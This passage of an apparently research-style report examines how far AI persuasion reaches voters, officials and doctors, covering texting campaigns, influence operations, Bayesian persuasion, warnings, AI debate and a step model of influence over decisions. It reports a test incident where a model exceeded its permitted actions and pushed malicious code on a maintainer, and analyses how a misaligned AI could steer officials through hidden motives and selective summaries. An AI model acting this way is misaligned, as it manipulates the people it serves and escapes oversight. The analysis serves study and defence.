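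The people who reply to these texts are also unlikely to be typical. Some will already support the candidate and others will write back only to complain, and both groups may respond to persuasion differently from paid participants. No randomised test appears to have measured the texts' effect on votes.

As a rough comparison, ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Turnout is a different outcome from opinion. A reminder to vote can also work on people who read it without answering, so the reply rate understates how many people the first message reaches. But anything the AI adds after that can influence only those who reply.

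A small average effect can still matter in a close election. If every 100 conversations in Wisconsin had won 10 votes, 10,000 conversations would have won 1,000. Taylor won easily, so 1,000 votes couldn't have changed the result, but some elections are decided by fewer.

Telling voters that they are talking with AI could reduce the reply rate further. Campaigns in North Dakota and California already have to say so in their first message. In the tuition experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, but those participants had already agreed to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that research in which participants can't avoid the outreach usually doesn't examine whether people consider it legitimate. Voters who don't consider it legitimate may ignore the text.

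Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks the problem is text messaging itself. She told Javaid that campaign texts used to work until campaigns overused them, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". A woman in Ohio told Javaid she sometimes received five political texts a day. If AI makes texting cheaper, campaigns may send more texts, and reply rates could fall for all of them.

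### Influence operations

Governments and other groups that run covert influence operations have fewer scruples than election campaigns, so their results might show what AI can do without legal limits. So far, there is much more public evidence that these operations take place than that they persuade people.

OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, from 2024, covered five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. AI had made posts easier to write, but the operations still had no audience, and several generated replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

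A network of automated accounts in the 2024 US election replied to other people's posts, where an audience already existed. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report published by Clemson University, found that the network mostly supported Republicans, although it also attacked Republican candidates in two primaries. It was fairly quiet until just before the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in late June. On several days after that, it posted more than 1,000 replies supporting Trump or attacking the Democrats. The replies addressed whatever issue the original post had raised.

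Those numbers measure what the network wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. Replying to popular posts solves part of the reach problem, because some readers will at least see the replies as they scroll. But a reader can easily ignore a stranger's reply, and a single reply is only a static message.

Other reported uses of AI are aimed at particular people. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. This is manipulation, since the employers didn't know whom they were hiring. It avoids the reach problem because recruiters read applications as part of their job. It can also work without persuading the average recruiter, since if one company in fifty hires a false applicant, applying to hundreds of companies will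 produce several jobs.

The institute also describes an incident in its own testing in the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers, like recruiters, have to read what strangers send them. The institute says such examples illustrate the risks but don't show how effective AI influence is.

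### Whether reach is the real limit

Tadepalli argues that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source, while the AI can write long, detailed paragraphs. Outside the laboratory, people ignore messages, distrust strangers and can leave at any moment. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part. He says getting someone's attention is difficult, and thinks shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

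Tadepalli's evidence includes the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. Polls also go wrong because of who answers them and who turns out to vote, and a four-point error is more than 20 times as large as the 0.17-point effect in the texting example. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements. The last polls would already have included any voters who had changed their minds by then. An AI-generated video also differs from a conversation with a frontier model, so its failure doesn't contradict the experiments. The results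 do make it unlikely that AI moved the electorate by several points in one party's favour, but the reply rates gave no reason to expect a shift that large.

The record of influence operations has a similar weakness, because it covers operations that were caught, and a successful one might never be reported. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out some kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls what a social media platform recommends.

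The argument that reach limits AI persuasion is stronger where it rests on direct measurements. Fewer than 2% of people answered the texts in Wisconsin and in the campaign Tadepalli cites, and fewer than 1% of those who saw the paid advertisement had a real exchange with the chatbot. Kalla's experiment also indicates that people who use a chatbot every day aren't necessarily open to persuasion by it, at least on a topic that seldom comes up. These results come from different teams using different methods, and they all suggest that the effects measured in surveys would be at least ten times smaller in the general public.

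That discount disappears under the conditions of the bookselling experiment. Nobody had to find or interrupt the participants, because they had brought their decision to the AI, and the open promotion changed nearly half of the choices it could have changed. An AI system's influence over someone may therefore depend less on how often they use it than on whether they ask it about the decision itself.

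The reply rate to mass texts is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular official. An unsolicited message to a minister will probably do no better than one to a voter, and her staff may delete it before she sees it. But if she asks an AI system to summarise the arguments for and against a bill, she has chosen to receive its message, and her only remaining protection is the second step in Zaller's model, where she accepts or rejects it.

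## How listeners resist, and the limit this sets

An official who asks an AI system for advice can still discount the answer. Economists have worked out how well this would protect a perfect reasoner, and experiments have measured how well it protects ordinary people.

### The limit for a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who chooses what evidence a listener will see. The listener knows how the speaker chooses it and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. This restricts the speaker, because the beliefs the listener might end up with must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

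Suppose a regulator starts with a belief m that a drug works, and approves it only if her belief reaches a threshold t, which is higher than m. Let p be the probability that the evidence brings her to approve. Her belief is at least t when she approves and at least 0 when she doesn't, and the average must be m, so

m ≥ p × t + (1 − p) × 0

which gives

p ≤ m/t

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor can therefore win a conviction at most 60% of the time (0.3/0.5). To reach that limit, he designs an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed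 the investigation to get convictions.

The limit is much tighter for drastic decisions. For example, a general might think there is a 5% chance that an enemy attack is under way, and retaliate only if he is 95% sure. A persuader could then get him to retaliate at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the time, which is hardly more than the 5% if he always knew the truth. Out of 10,000 such alarms, 500 would be real, and the persuader could get him to retaliate in at most 526 cases, about 26 of them by mistake.

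The limit is an average over many cases, calculated from the listener's starting belief. It doesn't restrict what happens in any one case. For example, if an attack really is under way, honest evidence may convince the general every time.

### How the limit breaks

Lying doesn't by itself let a speaker exceed the limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker reports the evidence truthfully, but they show that a speaker who is free to lie can do no better if the listener knows how the speaker behaves. Threats and bribes fall outside the theory because they can lower the threshold without changing anyone's beliefs.

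The limit doesn't hold when an AI system tells lies that the listener doesn't expect. Suppose the regulator starts with a 30% belief that a drug works and approves it if her belief reaches 50%. Suppose also that an honest trial is positive for 90% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't. One positive trial raises her belief to 66%, so she approves. If an AI system invents a positive trial for every drug and she believes the trials are honest, she will approve every drug, when the limit is 60% of them.

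An AI system that hides its motive can have almost as much influence without lying. Suppose a company runs ten trials of each drug, and the system shows the regulator only a positive one. About 89% of the useless drugs will have at least one positive trial by chance, so if she believes the system is neutral, she will approve about 92% of all drugs. If she knew that the system had picked the best of ten trials, the same result would raise her belief that the drug works only from 30% to 32%.

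Poor reasoning can also break the limit. Someone who starts at 5% and learns of one positive trial should move to 19%. If an AI system describes that trial in four ways and she counts it as four separate trials, she will reach 96%. A model that makes dozens of claims in one conversation gives its listener many chances to make this mistake.

Participants in persuasion experiments don't behave like the listener in the theory. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o could raise or lower belief, depending on which side it argued. A perfect reasoner who knew that the researchers had chosen the model's side at random would expect a good case either way, so neither conversation should have moved her on average. The limit therefore doesn't cap the effects in these experiments, but it suggests which information would help people resist.

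*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a test, based on the theory, in which language models played both the speaker and the listener. The best speaker, DeepSeek-R1, moved one listener by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with a single message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. It moved a different listener by 1.48 points with a single message, so the result depended heavily on the listener's weaknesses. Training a small model against a simulated listener increased how far it moved that listener over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and some of the improvement carried over to other listeners. A developer can therefore train a model to persuade without any human listeners, though the test didn't measure how people would respond.

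### Labels and warnings

If AI persuades partly because people don't know its motives, revealing those motives should make it less persuasive. Labeling a text only as coming from an AI should have less effect, because the label doesn't reveal the motives. Experimental results mostly fit these predictions.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message about a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The difference in effect between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

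Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults just before the rule took effect. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The small difference is unsurprising, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI.

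A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave earlier or become noticeably angrier.

A general warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. Trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to work by making people distrust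 AI in general.

The 48% may underestimate the warning's effect. The model argued against anyone with a clear opinion, and people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again. Some of the attitude change in the unwarned group was therefore probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. But people who have just read a warning may not want to admit that the AI convinced them, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

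Telling people that a model is politically biased also makes it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The first message reduced persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. Without a message, 34.4% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger version.

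In that experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and argued for the consensus among economists, so the attack helped people keep mistaken views. Participants who read the strong message wrote more and argued back more, but by the study's measures they didn't get better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A manipulator could use the same method to discredit an honest AI adviser. The strong message also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy.

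The table compares these results with those of the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

| What participants learned beforehand | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | No clear difference |
| You are talking with an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No clear difference (13.1 points against 12.6) |
| You are talking with an AI, and these are its instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Persuasion about 50% lower |
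| AI can have instructions to persuade you | Orchinik and Rand | Persuasion about 48% lower |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Persuasion 23% to 28% lower |
| The chatbot will promote some books, which have labels | Salvi and colleagues | No clear difference (55.5% chose a promoted book, against 61.2%) |

The bookselling result doesn't fit the pattern. Those participants did learn about the motive, but a rough calculation suggests that the warning removed at most about a third of the chatbot's persuasive effect, possibly because a sponsored book can still be a good book, so readers had little reason to resist. A warning may help more when people already have an opinion to defend.

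Even the best of these defences left about half the persuasive effect. All were tested under favourable conditions, with the warning shown immediately before the conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Disclosing a model's instructions depends on the operator's honesty, and it can't reveal a goal the model has acquired without its developer's knowledge.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

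An opponent can supply the information that a one-sided persuader leaves out. In the example of the ten drug trials, a second AI system could show the regulator the trials that failed. The corrections after the conspiracy experiments worked similarly, although the second model started only after the first had finished.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Irving and colleagues hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

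In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing from a single adviser and 60% with no help.

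Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. With a language model as the judge, this lowered the judge's accuracy when it heard from a single adviser and raised it when it heard from two debaters. More persuasive AI could therefore make people better informed if it always faced an equally skilled opponent. But the result depended on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story.

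Two later experiments used questions closer to real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views, and gave the models sources to cite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known developments in science and technology, without verified quotations. The table shows how often the human judges were right.

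| Study | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, against 60% with no help | 88%, against 60% with no help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0%, from 61.4% beforehand | 70.1%, from 63.2% beforehand |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8%, from 51.3% beforehand | 57.6%, from 41.3% beforehand |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, but the last result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so 57.6% accuracy could be no better than guessing. The group also started below the 50% that guessing would produce, so if some people had changed their answers at random, accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any help from the debate.

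Carro and colleagues also looked at groups of judges. Voting after the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while discussing the question as a group after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A committee that has heard both sides might therefore do well to vote before discussing the question, and to wait for more evidence when its members are unsure.

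*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in tests with AI judges on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, so an official might not need a full debate. If human judges behave similarly, debate will help most on factual questions with checkable evidence, and least when neither side knows the answer or the judge has no time to check.

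### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, so they must have ways of filtering what they hear. He calls this filtering "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier adds that propaganda mostly works on those who already agree with it, and that many people who accept a wild rumour never act on it.

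The small effects of political advertising fit this view, and so do the warning experiments, in which people argued back once they learned what the chatbot was trying to do. The view is harder to reconcile with how rarely people notice that an AI is misleading them. Claude talked many quiz taker​s out of correct answers, and in the UK experiments, prompts that made models less accurate didn't make them less persuasive. In the bookselling experiment, only 22% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. When those who did notice guessed which books were being promoted, they were right about 80% of the time, so the main problem was that most people weren't suspicious.

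Rahman and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their single adviser was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Judges were more likely to switch answers when the adviser was right. Those who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but those who started out right still switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

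Mercier's argument is consistent with these results if people need certain information to be vigilant. They need background knowledge to see that a claim is implausible, and some sign of a motive to doubt the speaker's intentions. When a chatbot gives fluent reasons about an unfamiliar subject, they have neither. A drug regulator is better able than most people to judge a company's case, since she knows the subject and what the company wants. But she may be much less careful with the AI assistant that her own office uses to summarise the case.

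## What experiments show about officials and professionals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can change the minds of serving officials, company executives or their staff. Persuasion tests of frontier models, such as those by Chen and colleagues, use members of the public, usually from paid online panels. Governments or companies may have run private tests, but the public evidence on key decision-makers is indirect. It comes mainly from experiments on whether legislators answer AI-written letters, whether officials respond to new research, and whether doctors follow AI advice that is wrong.

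### AI-written letters to legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether US state legislators would treat AI-written letters like human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers gave these to GPT-3 as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, roughly five each, assigning human and AI letters at random. They took a reply as a sign that the legislator's office found the letter credible, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

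*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 15.4% of letters written by AI and 17.3% of letters written by students. The difference is statistically significant but small. The two rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but the rate for AI letters was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

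Some legislators told the researchers how they spotted fakes. One AI letter came from a "Rebecca" who described herself as a single father. Others lacked any local detail, and some legislators represented districts so small that they could spot a fake from the name alone. Current models contradict themselves less often, and a sender could easily add local details, so the 2020 results probably understate how credible AI letters can be now.

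Kreps and Kriner measured replies, which don't show whether the letters changed legislators' votes or opinions, and many of the replies may have come from staff. The experiment is more informative about reach. Legislators' offices answered about one in six or seven AI-written letters, whereas fewer than 2% of voters replied to the AI campaign texts in 2026. Dealing with constituents' letters is part of a legislator's job, so her office is much more likely than a typical voter to read a first message, but getting her into a 14-minute conversation would be harder.

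Letters can also influence legislators through their number, because receiving many of them suggests that voters care. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which govern how internet providers treat traffic. Automated campaigns sent millions of them, but the manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% of all the comments were unique. A language model could word each comment differently. The comments wouldn't need good arguments, since their purpose would be to deceive officials about what the public wants.

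### Whether officials respond to evidence

Legislators may take little notice even of accurate information about the public. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 US state legislators to use an online dashboard that showed what their constituents thought about various policies. Only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions.

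Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because only about 260 legislators (11%) accepted the information they were offered, and about a fifth of those answered the follow-up survey. The first experiment could have failed to detect a reduction of up to a third in legislators' errors. The experiments show much more clearly that most legislators ignored free information they had good reason to want.

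Mayors in Brazil were far more receptive. In the first of two experiments, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then bid for the result of a real study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They bid 45 of their 100 tickets on average. After learning the result, they gave a new estimate, which was on average

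new belief = 0.68 × old belief + 0.32 × result of the study

For example, a mayor who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then learned of a study that found 0.1 would lower that estimate to about 0.3.

Individual officials varied a lot around this average. About 28% didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% moved past it. These shares are rough because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, which hides small changes and exaggerates others. Officials gave more weight to studies with many participants, which suggests that they paid some attention to quality. They gave the second study they saw about 30% less weight than the first, which is reasonable for someone who has already learned something. This suggests that each additional study would have less effect.

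The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% of those invited came. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that chance by 10 percentage points. This implies a persuasion rate of about 15% (0.10/0.68), close to that of the doorstep canvassing in New Haven.

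This is good evidence that a single presentation can change an official's decisions for more than a year, which is longer than the AI studies have followed anyone. But the policy was cheap, simple and supported by real research, and the mayors' own association organised the session. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. An AI system arguing for an expensive or unpopular decision would have none of these advantages unless the official already trusted it.

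In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville looked for biases in how officials use research. Their 400 participants, mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, included policymakers (21%), aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw hypothetical results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected, and estimated again.

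Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. The odds that they gave new results more than half the weight were about twice as high when the results were better than expected. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that, after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a perfect reasoner. The biased person would also be too confident, with a range of plausible values 31% narrower than the perfect reasoner's.

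A dishonest adviser could exploit both biases by showing an official small studies with surprisingly good results. But an error of 0.4 points is modest. Hiding failed studies, as in the example of the ten drug trials, would probably mislead her much more.

Evidence also affected how participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. When the results for cash transfers were 1 point better, participants gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like the participants. Someone who wants to influence a minister might therefore have more success persuading the person who writes her briefing than persuading her directly.

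But correcting a fact doesn't always change a position. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, but that correcting this error didn't change their opinions. A minister may support a benefit because of her values or her party's position, and new figures would then give her little reason to reconsider.

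### How the options are described

Someone who prepares a decision for an official also chooses how to word it. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested how much wording and context affect politicians by giving several decision tasks to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and the same tasks to ordinary citizens.

In one task, 155 politicians chose between a certain outcome and a gamble during a disease outbreak. Some read about the numbers of people who would be saved and others about the numbers who would die, although the outcomes were the same. In another, 382 politicians decided whether to spend a further $100 million on a government loan programme that had lost money. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these results:

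| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the text described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when the text described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |

The wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. An AI assistant drafting a list of options could use this effect without making a false claim or leaving anything out, so a fact-check wouldn't reveal it. The choice was hypothetical, though, and a real official would usually hear the options described in several ways before deciding.

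Sheffer and colleagues interpret the vote on the loan programme as a tendency to throw good money after bad, but this is doubtful. The text also said that department officials expected the extra spending to recover both the new money and the earlier loss, so anyone who believed this forecast had a good reason to vote yes. Politicians were also no more likely to extend the programme when it had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million (81% and 86%). They may trust forecasts from civil servants more than citizens do, which would be a weakness if an AI system had written the forecast.

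The politicians also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy the text presented as the status quo. However, *In a league of their own*, a chapter that compares Dutch local politicians with students, notes that some studies find no gap between politicians and other people, some find mostly differences, and some fall in between. This evidence gives little reason to assume that politicians are immune to effects that work on everyone else, but it is not enough to conclude that they reason worse.

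### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors already use AI advice, and several trials have examined what happens when that advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews some of this research. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians read descriptions of patients along with an AI system's recommendations. When the recommendations were systematically biased, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

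*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a language model made physicians more accurate overall, although some relied on it when it was wrong.

In another trial, wrong advice did very little damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without help from an AI model. Pathologists were less accurate with the AI's help in 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. In 12 of these (0.2% of the total), the pathologist had adopted the model's mistake.

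The 0.2% is a share of all observations, and the model's advice was presumably good in most of them, so the figure doesn't show how well pathologists resist bad advice. If the model was wrong in 5% of observations, pathologists adopted about one in twenty of its mistakes. If it was wrong in only 1%, they adopted about one in four. If a system deliberately gave wrong advice, the share of wrong advice that doctors accept would matter more.

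Doctors also fail to benefit fully from good AI advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, GPT-4 diagnosed well by itself, but doctors who could use it did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took more time. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion, but doctors and AI together weren't clearly better than AI alone. If AI could easily persuade professionals to accept its answers, its good answers should have helped these doctors more.

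These trials mix two ways in which advice can work. A doctor may defer to a tool because it is usually right, without considering its reasons, or the tool may argue her into a conclusion she would otherwise reject. Deference is often sensible. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI tool does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the tool is right is

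(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

A decision-maker should usually follow an AI tool with a good record. But someone who controlled the tool could make it give a false answer only in the case that mattered. The tool's record would then make the decision-maker less likely to catch the false answer, even if the tool was poor at arguing.

Deference alone could explain Jabbour and colleagues' results, since the recommendations lowered accuracy without any conversation. *AI Consilium* also cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues that is closer to persuasion, in which explanations written by a language model influenced whether clinicians accepted its advice. A trial could separate deference from persuasion by giving doctors the same wrong answer with or without an argument, from a tool they had or hadn't learned to trust. More persuasive models would be more dangerous if the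 argument made the main difference, but if trust did, a reliable model that wasn't persuasive could be just as dangerous.

Experiments on doctors are also an imperfect guide to how ministers and generals would respond to AI, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer that can eventually be checked, while many political and military decisions can never be tested so clearly.

### Whether knowledge, accountability and other safeguards help

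Knowing a subject well seems to make people change their views less. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed members of the public. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, people who knew the research on a programme well usually changed their estimates less. Policymakers knew this research less well than researchers did but were more certain of their estimates. They gave new results about as much weight as online workers did. The biases also didn't differ clearly between these groups, although with only about 84 policymakers the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

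The results for mayors give less support to the idea that knowledge protects against persuasion. Mayors who had already run a programme for young children changed their estimates as much as the others, and those with a college education changed them more. Older mayors changed theirs less. Hjort and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive. Changing less is an advantage only when the new information is misleading. Both experiments used real or plausible research results, so they can't show whether experts are better at recognising a bad argument.

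Accountability has made little difference so far. Sheffer and colleagues asked some politicians to imagine that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote on the loan programme. Of these politicians, 81% supported extending the programme, compared with 86% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Real scrutiny may have a stronger effect. Brazilian mayors who could not run again responded to research about as much as those who could.

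Advisers could check a persuader's claims, but they can also pass them on. After Hjort and colleagues' session on tax letters, the mayors changed their beliefs, and so did their tax officials. None of these experiments compared officials who could consult advisers with officials who couldn't, so they don't show which effect is larger.

The experiments also didn't vary how much time officials had to decide. Time pressure probably has opposing effects on how easily officials are persuaded, since busy officials ignore more messages but rely more on summaries of the ones they read.

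The most important gap in this evidence is the lack of real high-stakes decisions. The biggest real decisions in these studies were whether to send reminder letters to taxpayers and how to divide a small amount of aid money. In theory, officials should be harder to persuade when a decision is drastic, but nobody has randomly varied the stakes to test whether serving officials demand more evidence for such decisions.

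## From persuading people to controlling decisions

To get a regulator to approve a dangerous drug by argument alone, an AI system needs five things to happen:

1. Access: its message gets to her, or to someone who briefs her.
2. Attention: she reads the message and thinks about it.
3. Changed belief: she comes to think that she should approve the drug.
4. Costly action: she signs the approval, knowing that she will have to answer for it.
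5. Holding: the approval survives objections from her advisers, other agencies and rival companies.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is a product:

P(control) = P(access) × P(attention) × P(belief) × P(action) × P(holding)

Each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. If every factor were 50%, the system would get its approval about 3% of the time. Raising the chance of persuasion, the third step, to 100% would increase this only to about 6%. But if persuasion stayed at 50% and the regulator already used the system every day, so that access and attention were certain, the chance would be 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an ordinary model that an official consults may be more dangerous than a far more persuasive one whose messages she never opens.

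| Step | Closest evidence | How well it supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Legislators' offices answered 15.4% of AI-written letters | Fairly well for an office, though many replies may have come from staff |
| Attention | Fewer than 2% of voters replied to campaign texts, but shoppers often took an AI bookseller's advice | Poorly for unsolicited messages, well for advice that someone asked for |
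| Changed belief | AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters | Well for the public, but nobody has tested serving officials |
| Costly action | AI got people to sign petitions and donate part of £1 | Well for cheap actions, not at all for costly ones |
| Holding | AI's effect on opinions fell to 1.9 points after five to ten months | No test with advisers or rivals, and the decay counts against it |

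The third step has the best support. Hackenburg and colleagues report that among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. The share that AI persuaded must be somewhat lower than 48%, because a few people would have crossed the middle of the scale on a second rating anyway.

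There is much less evidence on the last two steps. No experiment has made participants risk a job or a reputation, or tested whether a persuaded official sticks to a decision while her advisers argue against it. A decision that takes months gives the advisers an advantage, because persuasion can fade. By the follow-up survey, most of AI's effect had gone, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. The effect of one conversation has plenty of time to wear off while a bill goes through several votes over a year, but not before an order to launch a missile.

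Rivals will also have AI, and if both sides of a dispute can use the best systems, some of the systems' persuasive effects may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Routes that need less persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure open argument, which requires all five steps. Other routes to the same decision skip some of them.

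A trusted assistant already has access to the official and holds her attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that AI systems will influence both how people think and what information they see. It says much of this influence wouldn't require lies, because a system can highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. The essay doesn't defend this claim in much detail, but it is easy to see how it could work. If an assistant cuts a 200-page file to two pages, the official never sees 99% of the text, and she can't tell from the summary whether something important is missing.

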